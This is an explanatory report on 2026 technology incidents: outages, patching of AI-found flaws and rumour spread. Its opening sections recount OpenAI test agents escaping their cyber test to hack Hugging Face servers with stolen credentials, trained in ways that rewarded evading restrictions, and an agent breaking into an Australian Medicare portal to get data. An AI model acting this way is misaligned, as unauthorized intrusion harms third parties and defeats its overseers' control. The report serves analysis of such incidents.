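During the intrusion, the agents used stolen credentials, ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. A defender watching the servers would have had good reason to call this an attack.

The intrusion began with OpenAI's test, but part of the cause may be how OpenAI trained the prototype. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

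The evidence indicates that nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in. The company wanted its models to hack only the targets inside the test. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before the attack went ahead. In this report, an agent's reasoning does not count as intent, so the event was a model failure.

Hugging Face's evidence on intent was ambiguous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive cloud command the agent sent was set to only simulate the action. This suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but a careful spy might do the same.

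Responsibility is still in dispute. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US computer-crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, and the courts held him guilty even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff apparently did not mean their agents to enter Hugging Face at all. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly noted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

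### California's case that the harm was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit alleges a public nuisance and breaches of the state's unfair competition law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it asks a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue.

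OpenAI's own reports contain the best evidence for this view. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service, and OpenAI took it offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

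In its defence, OpenAI could say that it repaired the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then found a previously unknown one. OpenAI also wrote that the leaders of the July response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. That explains the decision to resume testing, but it also supports California's claim of poor oversight. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

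The suit concerns how careless OpenAI was. It does not conflict with calling the event a model failure, because foreseeable harm can still be unintended. The record makes it hard to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen an escape after 5 July. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was harder to predict, although OpenAI's later review found that agents in other training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

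### The same event with a Chinese model

Schneier also imagined that the model belonged to a Chinese company, and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same, with stolen credentials and thousands of automated commands, except that the server name would have belonged to a Chinese company.

The company might then have explained that a test had gone wrong. But a state using the company as cover would probably give the same explanation, so the statement would barely change the probability that the incident was an attack. The agents' original instructions and raw logs would be better evidence, if outsiders whom both governments trusted could examine them. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access within weeks. A Chinese company might refuse, or its government might forbid it, and American officials could mistake an innocent refusal for guilt.

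"Crisis" may still be too strong a word. Governments have tolerated much larger espionage campaigns, and this intrusion reached little customer data. The greatest danger would have been in the first days, when officials knew of a Chinese connection but could not explain it.

Investigators would also have to distinguish the maker of a model from its user. If the agents had run on an open-weight Chinese model, their operator could have been anywhere. In this case, Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to defend itself against the agents of OpenAI, another American company, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes.

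### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but the government in Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website on 19 June 2026 until OpenAI told it in September.

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* explains that the agent was asked to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. After failing to get the data elsewhere, it broke into a statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. This is a clearer model failure than the Hugging Face case because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

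Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date (2026, Australian Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia |
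| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI caused most of the delay, including about four weeks after it had documented the breach. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI later agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

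The wording of the message and the choice of recipient probably added to the delay. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and emailed the agency's inbox for public tips. The email did say that a model had used the weakness to read files, but staff began by checking whether the weakness was real. Senior officials might have received the email sooner if it had begun by stating that OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal on 19 June.

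## Were the United States outages of November 2026 connected?

In the Medicare case, an AI agent broke into a government website and the government did not notice. Five months later, between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large systems in the United States failed visibly. Many people suspected an attack, but investigators found no sign of one. Engineers can look for the cause of each failure separately, but that does not settle whether six failures in six days are too many to be chance.

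### The failures and their stated causes

The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* collected most of the explanations below. The details about United Airlines come from The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) and Protos (2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A latent defect that overwhelmed servers under load | Microsoft traced the defect to a fix from July |
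| Friday 13 November | Air traffic control communications | A flood of data after router work in Arkansas | The companies involved still disagree in December |
| Monday 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | Suggestions of a link to patching, unconfirmed |
| Monday 16 November | United Airlines, with about 150 flights delayed | A technology failure; pilots reported losing aircraft data | Little |
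| Tuesday 17 November | Apple services, including iCloud and Apple Pay | An unspecified internal update | Little |
| Tuesday 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance | Officials link it to an urgent security patch |

The NSA's network appeared to be fixed by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. Even after it came back, the agency staggered employees' arrival times because it feared the network could not handle everyone signing on at once.

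### How work on one router stopped flights nationwide

L3Harris, a technology contractor, owns and operates the network that carries radio and radar data between Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) air traffic sites. It has been replacing old copper lines with fibre. As part of this work, it is installing devices that let older equipment communicate over the newer lines. The devices are made by Juniper, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

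Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, an undetected fault in the main fibre line kept the device from being configured properly. Bedford said the technician forced the change through anyway, which set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and flooded the network with signals.

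Controllers at the Indianapolis centre were the first to have trouble talking to flight crews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The problem started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and to several facilities that guide planes into and out of airports. The FAA halted departures nationwide. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

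Engineers traced the flood to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Older routers were receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's report on the FAA's account of 15 November. A modern network would handle that load easily. L3Harris blocked both sites, and the FAA turned off broadcasting on the devices there and on about 60 similar devices elsewhere. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,460 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage. It was the longest stoppage since 11 September 2001.

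The FAA's first statement mentioned only communication problems at several centres, which left room for fears of an attack. The last national stoppage, in January 2023, had raised the same fears until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files. This time, national security agencies told the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, that there had been no cyberattack. Duffy still asked the FBI to join the team examining the Arkansas device, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. That was sensible, because the network's recovery didn't rule out an attack. The network recovered after engineers cut off two sites, so the flood came from those sites, but the same could have happened if an intruder had controlled the devices there.

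### The dispute over the cause

Within two days, officials were publicly treating the stoppage as an accident, but they have not agreed on what kind. On 14 November Bedford said the cause could be a faulty installation, a faulty configuration or a bad piece of technology. The first two would point to L3Harris and the last to HPE.

On 17 November the FAA paused further installations. According to Democratic senators' figures cited in NBC Palm Springs' *FAA Pauses New Juniper Router Installations After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), L3Harris planned to install 3,648 of the devices, had installed about 400 and had 69 in operation. HPE replied that its equipment had worked as configured, and objected to the word "router". *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers* (Burke and Narcisi, 2026) cites a source who said the device converts copper connections to fibre and can multicast, or send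 the same data to many recipients. The source also said nobody had found that it malfunctioned.

L3Harris at first said little about the cause. On 30 November, the night before Bedford's testimony, L3Harris (2026) blamed an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The company said it had asked "the router manufacturer", which it did not name, for a software change. Most readers would have assumed this was HPE, but HPE told the Associated Press the next day that it had received no such request (Travel Noire, 2026).

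The explanation seems to be that the request went to Cisco, which made the older routers that the flood overwhelmed. This comes from *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The article also describes an unpublished Cisco post-mortem. According to Cisco, L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on Juniper devices at the edge of the network, although devices with that feature belong nearer the centre. Cisco also said that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption.

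Even the government's two witnesses gave different explanations. Bedford emphasised the forced installation on a faulty line. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Duffy told senators a day later that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, which made data circulate in a loop, and called it "our vendor's error".

| Who | Explanation | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible | Dozens of devices of the same model were already running |
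| HPE | The device worked as configured | Leaves open whether the configuration was safe |
| Cisco | L3Harris put a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network | Cisco made the routers that became overloaded |
| Bedford | A technician forced an installation on a line with a hidden fault | The FAA has not been able to interview the technician |
| Duffy | L3Harris misconfigured the device, which created a data loop | Duffy says the FAA lacks the logs |

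Most of these accounts can be true together. The broadcasting feature may have been a latent fault, harmless at dozens of sites until something disturbed the network. The forced installation would then have triggered the failure, and the old routers would have been unable to handle the load. This would explain why the Amarillo device ran for about three weeks before it caused trouble. However, this explanation is only inferred from testimony and from reporting on Cisco's document, and each company has a reason to emphasise the step that another company controlled. So does the FAA, which tests new equipment, supervises the contractor and wants $50 billion from Congress for modernisation.

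The logs might settle the matter, but the parties also disagree about access to them. Duffy told the Senate on 2 December, "I can’t get the logs because they own it," according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris says FAA officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be accurate if the company let officials read the logs there but did not give them copies. Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

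Investigators determined within days whether the outages were deliberate. After three weeks they had a fair outline of the mechanism but had not yet established who was responsible. An official who announces that there was no attack has ruled out one possible cause, and may know very little about the others.

### The case for a coordinated attack

Senior officials soon rejected the hypothesis that the outages were a coordinated attack. On 17 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said he was "fairly confident" that they were neither a cyberattack nor the coordinated work of a state, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events "completely unrelated". The next day the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told Congress that the bureau's cyber teams had taken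 part in the investigations "from day one" and had found no malicious activity, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also saw no indication of an attack. His view carries more weight than the administration's because the administration had an interest in calming people, while Warner had access to intelligence and little reason to protect the administration.

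Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, raised a fair objection in the Los Angeles Times. Companies were saying that they did not know the cause but that it was not an attack, and Rogers asked how they could rule out an attack without knowing the cause. In principle they can, as investigators did with the Illinois water pump, but only after searching for the traces an intruder would leave. A thorough search takes time, and Spain's took 50 days after the Iberian blackout. Clayton's statement about the NSA's network came on the day it failed, so it was weaker evidence than the same statement would have been a month later.

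Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, who argued that Chinese hackers inside the NSA's network would either destroy it or stay silent, and that a partial outage looks more like a bad update. His argument has some force, but the Triton malware allegedly shut down the Saudi refinery by mistake, so hackers may also cause outages they didn't intend.

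The background risk of an attack was high. The United States was in a conflict with Iran, and on 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were using ARTEX, an AI platform, to automate intrusions. That raises the prior probability of an attack on any given system, but it does little to make a coordinated attack fit these failures. The attackers would have needed to plant a defect in Microsoft's software by July and make it fail one day before a technician in Arkansas forced an installation on a damaged line. A state might manage one of these steps, but each further step makes a coordinated attack less likely. The documented faults also explain the two largest failures without any attacker.

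This reasoning is weaker for JPMorgan, United and Apple, which published only brief explanations. Someone could have attacked one of them without attacking the rest. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Such a team would be most useful for the failures the public knows least about.

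### How surprising is a week with six failures?

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. Whether coincidence is improbable depends on how often major outages normally happen, and there is no agreed figure for that.

Suppose that major outages occur independently at a steady average of m a week. The number in any one week then has a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k outages is

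P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If m, the average number of outages per week, is 1.5 (an invented figure), the probability of six or more in a given week is 0.45%. This is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because nobody picked this week in advance. People noticed it because it was unusual, and they would have noticed any other such week too. The probability that a year contains at least one such week is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^52, or about 21%.

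Even this figure is too low for the question people were asking, because it only counts failures that fall within the same calendar week. The November failures ran from a Thursday to a Tuesday. If any seven-day stretch counts, the yearly probability rises to roughly 55%. The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates.

| Average number of major outages a week | Six or more in a given week | At least one such calendar week in a year | At least one such seven-day stretch in a year (approximate) |
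|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 3% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.45% | 21% | 55% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% | 90% |

Tripling the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the cluster almost 300 times as likely in a calendar year. Whether coincidence is a plausible explanation therefore depends mostly on the rate, which depends on what counts as a major outage.

The lists from that week differ. The Los Angeles Times also named six failures, but with the hotel company Marriott in place of United. Protos added Workday, whose payroll and time-clock software went down over the weekend, and the National Weather Service's website, which was out for about an hour. Together these sources name nine failures. If an hour-long outage of a weather website counts as a major failure, then major failures probably happen several times a week and the cluster is unremarkable.

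Counting only very large failures lowers both the usual rate and the November total. Protos mentions five earlier infrastructure failures in 2026, among them the loss of Virginia's data centres from the grid and an outage at the railway company CSX. If those were all the very large ones, the rate was about 0.1 a week. By that standard, only the Microsoft outage and the flight stoppage clearly qualify in November. The chance of two or more such failures in at least one calendar week of the year is about 22%, nearly the same as for six at the higher rate. Six in a week would be practically impossible by chance at the lower rate, but that comparison sets the rate of very large failures against a count that includes smaller ones.

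Attention can cause that mistake without anyone intending it. After the Microsoft outage and the flight stoppage, reporters had good reason to cover a slow bank or a 90-minute delay at one airline, and people were passing on rumours about the next failure. Suppose that 0.5 outages a week get national coverage in a quiet month, and that after two big ones the threshold for coverage falls and three a week do. The chance that at least four more make the news in the following week rises from 0.2% to 35%, even though systems are failing no more often than before.

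The best available check comes from Rob Karas, a deputy branch chief at CISA, whose team compared the recent number of network outages with the previous 52 weeks. Karas said on 18 November that outages were "up a little bit", but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026). This supports the view that the outages happened close together by chance and drew more attention as a result. However, MeriTalk describes the comparison as covering "last week", which may leave out the failures of Monday and Tuesday. The count also treats a brief outage at a small provider the same as the grounding of every airline, so it cannot show whether large failures had become more common.

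### The rush to patch flaws found with AI

The most likely common cause was a security warning that made many organisations change their systems at the same time. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch the flaws immediately or take affected systems offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who connect the NSA's outage to this work. Clayton also made this connection on television, saying that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching.

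*Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials and companies told Congress in briefings that such patching had contributed to the outages. In the same article, Warner argued that AI was finding flaws at "unprecedented speed" and putting pressure on everyone to patch at once. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said only that faster patching could possibly cause more frequent outages.

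The consensus went further than the public evidence. When Mother Jones reviewed the outages, it found that only the NSA's had an explicit public link to AI. The other five look like this:

- Microsoft's defect arrived with a fix in July, three months before the PHP warning.
- The FAA's failure involved the replacement of hardware on an ageing copper line.
- JPMorgan blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch. The Cato Institute attributes the banks' outages to security patches, which goes beyond what the bank has said.
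- Apple blamed an internal update. That could have been a security patch or almost anything else.
- United's failure has no public link to patching.

Two unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW, a news site on government technology, that most of the outages appeared to come from rapid patching. They may know things that the companies have not published, but "most" is hard to reconcile with the two best-documented failures. CISA urged organisations on 17 November to patch a critical flaw in Java, but that cannot explain earlier failures.

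Clayton's own description was broader, covering patching, upgrading and replacing hardware. Nearly all of that week's explained failures followed some change to a system, but changes cause many outages in any week. If 70% of all outages follow a change (again an invented figure), the chance that at least four of any six do is 74%, so this pattern in November is weak evidence of a special cause.

At the hearing on 18 November, Clayton called the incidents unrelated, and Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences", since everyone was "frantically patching systems". The two claims are partly compatible, because the failures could have had separate mechanisms while the rush to patch made failures of this sort more frequent. In the Poisson example, doubling the rate from 1.5 to 3 failures a week makes six or more in a given week about 19 times as likely (8.4% rather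 than 0.45%), so a cluster is some evidence that the rate has risen.

The evidence for a connection is weaker without the Microsoft and FAA failures, which patching cannot explain. That leaves four failures, and at the ordinary rate of 1.5 a week, four or more happen in 6.6% of weeks, or three or four times a year. The most defensible reading is that the six were mostly separate accidents, that urgent patching caused the NSA failure and may have contributed to one or more of the three poorly explained ones, and that the two largest fell on consecutive days by chance.

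Later data could overturn this reading. A months-long rush to patch should keep the number of outages high for months, especially among organisations with old systems, whereas after a coincidence the number should be normal in the following weeks. CISA already has a year of weekly counts for comparison, but it would need to break those counts down by outage size and by whether a security patch came first. To make that possible, companies would have to report more than "an internal update".

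## Do false explanations travel faster than corrections?

False explanations usually start earlier than corrections, and that early start can matter more than any difference in speed. When planes are grounded, anyone can immediately write that hackers did it, but an honest correction has to wait until someone has examined the network. During the failures of November 2026, people online had already decided on the cause while engineers were still investigating.

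### What a head start is worth

Suppose a rumour begins with 10 readers and its audience doubles every hour. A correction appears six hours later, also with 10 readers. If it spreads at the same speed, it stays six doublings behind, so it has 1/64 of the rumour's audience for as long as both keep growing.

The correction must double 18 times in its first 12 hours, or once every 40 minutes, to catch up with the rumour by then. In general, if the rumour doubles every D minutes, a correction that starts d hours late and has T hours to catch up must double every D × T ÷ (T + d) minutes.

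| Hours since the rumour began | Rumour | Correction, doubling every hour | Correction, doubling every 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 640 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 40,960 | 640 | 5,120 |
| 18 | 2,621,440 | 40,960 | 2,621,440 |

A rumour's audience can't grow like this for long, because eventually everyone it can reach has heard it. The correction can then catch up. If both end up reaching the same three million people, the correction does so six hours later, when some of those people will already have acted on the rumour.

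A larger first audience can make up for a late start. The six-hour delay leaves the correction with 1/64 as many readers as the false explanation, so an agency whose correction starts with 640 readers instead of 10 matches it immediately. Publishing an hour sooner raises the fraction from 1/64 to 1/32.

### True and false stories on Twitter

The example assumes that people pass on the rumour and the correction equally readily. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tested this assumption on nearly all the fact-checked stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The data cover about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from one original tweet, involving about three million people. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories, and their verdicts agreed in 95–98% of cases.

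On Twitter, false stories reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet chains for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so follower counts do not explain the gap. After allowing for such differences, a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. False stories were also newer to the people who shared them, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

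Fact-checkers may choose unusual rumours, so the researchers had three students judge more than 13,000 other cascades, and the results were nearly identical. The paper also cites contrary evidence from an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which found that true rumours received more shares each.

The study is only indirect evidence about crises. It compared the spread of true and false stories, not of each rumour and its correction. Natural disasters were the smallest of its seven topics, and the gap in spread between true and false stories was widest in politics. The study also could not include claims that were still unsettled, as most explanations are in the first hours of an outage.

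Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed these data, comparing only cascades of the same size. The differences in shape between true and false news, such as how many steps a story travels from its source, largely disappeared. Large cascades tend to be deep and wide whatever they contain, and more of the false ones were large. They conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

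A small difference in infectiousness is enough to make false stories spread further. If each share of a true story leads to 0.90 further shares on average, and each share of a false one to 0.95, the branching model used earlier for equipment failures gives average totals of 10 and 20 shares. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with false stories spreading further, but it removes the reason to think they spread by a special route that officials could block. It doesn't show whether explanations of outages are more infectious than other news.

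Both papers depend on reconstructed paths. Twitter credits every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who saw the story from whom (*Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, 2024). Larger cascades leave more room for error. Counts of how many people shared a story are more reliable than measures of the cascade's depth.

### The false Associated Press post of 2013

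On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% in roughly two minutes. Vosoughi and colleagues put the loss in share values at $130 billion. Trading programs that scan headlines probably sped up the fall.

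Prices recovered within a few more minutes, as AP staff announced that the account had been hacked and the White House said the president was fine. This correction was unusually quick because it didn't need an investigation: reporters were already in the White House and could tell that nothing had exploded. If the post had blamed hackers for a real power cut, nobody could have refuted it in five minutes. Even with such a quick correction, investors who sold at the bottom had no way to recover their money.

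### Why a correction may not undo a belief

People can accept a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when asked why the fire was so fierce.

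The effect shrank when the messages supplied another cause by giving evidence of arson. A denial alone leaves the event unexplained, and readers tend to fall back on the explanation they already have. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 such studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that corrections helped but, on average, left the false claim with a small influence. Corrections are therefore worth making, and later research has rarely found that they strengthen the false belief, which some psychologists had feared.

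"It was not an attack" is the least effective kind of correction officials can give during an outage. Corrections that give the actual cause work better, but at that point nobody has found it. The true cause may also be hard to follow, and most people can picture a hacker more easily than a bad update to an antivirus program. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, many posts blamed a coming world war or a plot by the World Economic Forum. Legit.ng's *Conspiracy theories take off after global IT crash* quotes Michael Mosser, a disinformation researcher at the University of Texas, who said that factual rebuttals were difficult because the issue was so technical.

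### The blackout predicted for 17 November 2026

In autumn 2026, posts in several languages warned that the power, the internet or both would fail on 17 November and stay down for up to 90 days. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test* (2026) quotes one version, which said that hackers would empty every bank account while "an advanced AI system" repaired the internet.

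The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had in fact announced in September that it would test the national alert system that day by interrupting radio and television for about a minute. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* lists other real developments that people added to the rumour, including a national emergency over the security of the power grid, declared in August, and FORTRESS America, a military programme to keep bases supplied during disruptions. In Europe, according to Mediafax's *Blackout pe 17 noiembrie* (2026), the rumour also drew on official advice to keep enough supplies for 72 hours and on an episode of *The Simpsons*.

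| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| September | FEMA announces the test |
| Late October | The rumour begins |
| 28 October | FEMA posts a reminder that the test will air only on radio and television |
| 12–13 November | The Microsoft outage and the nationwide flight stoppage |
| 14 November | A TikTok account posts an altered video in which President Trump announces a 90-day blackout |
| 16 November | FEMA says there is "no secret emergency" |
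| 17 November | Fact-checks circulate from the morning; the test runs at about 2:20 p.m. and no blackout follows |

The fact-checking site PolitiFact traced the video to footage of Trump speaking about other subjects on 9 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The account used the video to urge people to buy cryptocurrency before the claimed blackout. PBS News published a PolitiFact correction in *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) at 1:17 p.m. on the 17th, about an hour before the test and three days after the video.

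Delay in correcting the rumour only partly explains its spread, because FEMA had published the relevant facts a month before the rumour began. The outages then seemed to confirm it. La Nación's *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* reports an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas of more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles about a "worldwide outage". They drew over 95 million views in a week, and a researcher at the institute said the material "exploded" after airports and banks went offline.

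These rumours spread furthest when mainstream and clickbait outlets gave them alarming headlines, often above articles that debunked them. People who read only those headlines would have seen the rumour without the correction. View counts overstate the number of people reached, because one person can account for many views.

Some people acted on the warnings. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* cites a Bloomberg report of Costco customers buying emergency supplies. Storing a few days' extra water does little harm, and governments recommend keeping some, but the same rumour could have led people to withdraw their savings.

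### What the bot figures mean

Two days after the test, Sabin (2026) reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, had examined posts about six of the outages. PeakMetrics estimated that suspected bots wrote roughly 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories.

| Outage | Posts examined | Share from suspected bots |
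|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Conspiracy-related | 26% |
| Workday | Conspiracy-related | 34% |
| Workday | All others | 27% |
| Bank of America | Conspiracy-related | 31% |
| Chase | Linking the outage to other disruptions | 28% |

If suspected bots wrote 27% of ordinary posts about Workday, a payroll company, a figure near 30% for conspiracy posts may be close to normal. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts about the Workday outage promoted a conspiracy theory. Suspected bots would have written 68 of those (34%) and 216 of the other 800 (27%). Deleting all the suspected bots' posts would lower the conspiratorial share only from 20% to 18%.

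That calculation leaves out any human posts that the bots prompted. PeakMetrics told Sabin that most of the bot activity aimed to game the platforms' algorithms. If that worked, the bots made some theories more visible than the counts suggest. Graphika's *Don’t blame it on the bots* argues that bots often join a story that influential people have already started, and can make it look bigger without changing what many people see. In the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues, bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so they could not explain the difference in how the two spread.

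PeakMetrics did not establish who ran the accounts. It saw some foreign influence and a small number of accounts aligned with foreign states, but couldn't say how many of the bots had such ties. The Cato Institute went further, suggesting that some of the hostility to AI after the outages seemed "intentional, or at least coordinated", and citing reports of bot activity. The published percentages don't establish coordination. The most popular theory PeakMetrics found was that the outages were all connected, and senators were saying this too.

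PeakMetrics also found that speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on the second day, when almost one in five posts offered an alternative explanation. This fits the idea that rumours grow while people wait for an answer. But Sabin doesn't give the first day's share, so part of the increase may reflect more people talking about the outage.

Blaming bots can itself be a false explanation. In October 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and a Cloudflare chart showed a fall in Yandex's "bot" traffic. Within four days, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told a security conference that social media had become calmer because Russian bots had vanished. Mother Jones' *Drone strikes didn’t take out a Russian bot farm* (2026) explains that the chart counted web crawlers, which index pages for a search engine. An analyst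 compared posts from 76 politicians of Germany's AfD party and 136 pro-Trump accounts with their normal levels and found only ordinary daily variation.

Zelenskyy later qualified the statement, according to Garbage Day's *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away*. The newsletter also reports that X (formerly Twitter) published a notice on the day of the first strike about checks that accounts are run by real people. If bots did go quieter, those checks are a more likely cause than the strikes.

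### Crowd-written notes and chatbots

On X, volunteers can write a note that adds context to a misleading post. The note appears publicly only after people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. This rule keeps out partisan notes but delays the rest, and in the first hours of an outage the raters may have no evidence to agree on.

A Washington Post analysis found that published notes about the 2024 US election typically took more than 11 hours to appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes were never published, and that those published took about 14 days on average, down from over 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can inflate an average, so this figure does not contradict the shorter typical delay.

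Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that attaching a community note to a post on X cut later reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note had already happened when the note appeared. X has let AI programs draft notes since 2025, which speeds up the writing, but notes must still wait for human ratings.

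Many people now check rumours by asking a chatbot. When Hindustan Times checked the blackout rumour, Grok, the chatbot built into X, correctly answered that officials had planned only a one-minute test. That question was fairly easy because FEMA had published the answer weeks before. The cause of an outage that began an hour ago is harder to establish, because a chatbot that searches the web may find little except speculation.

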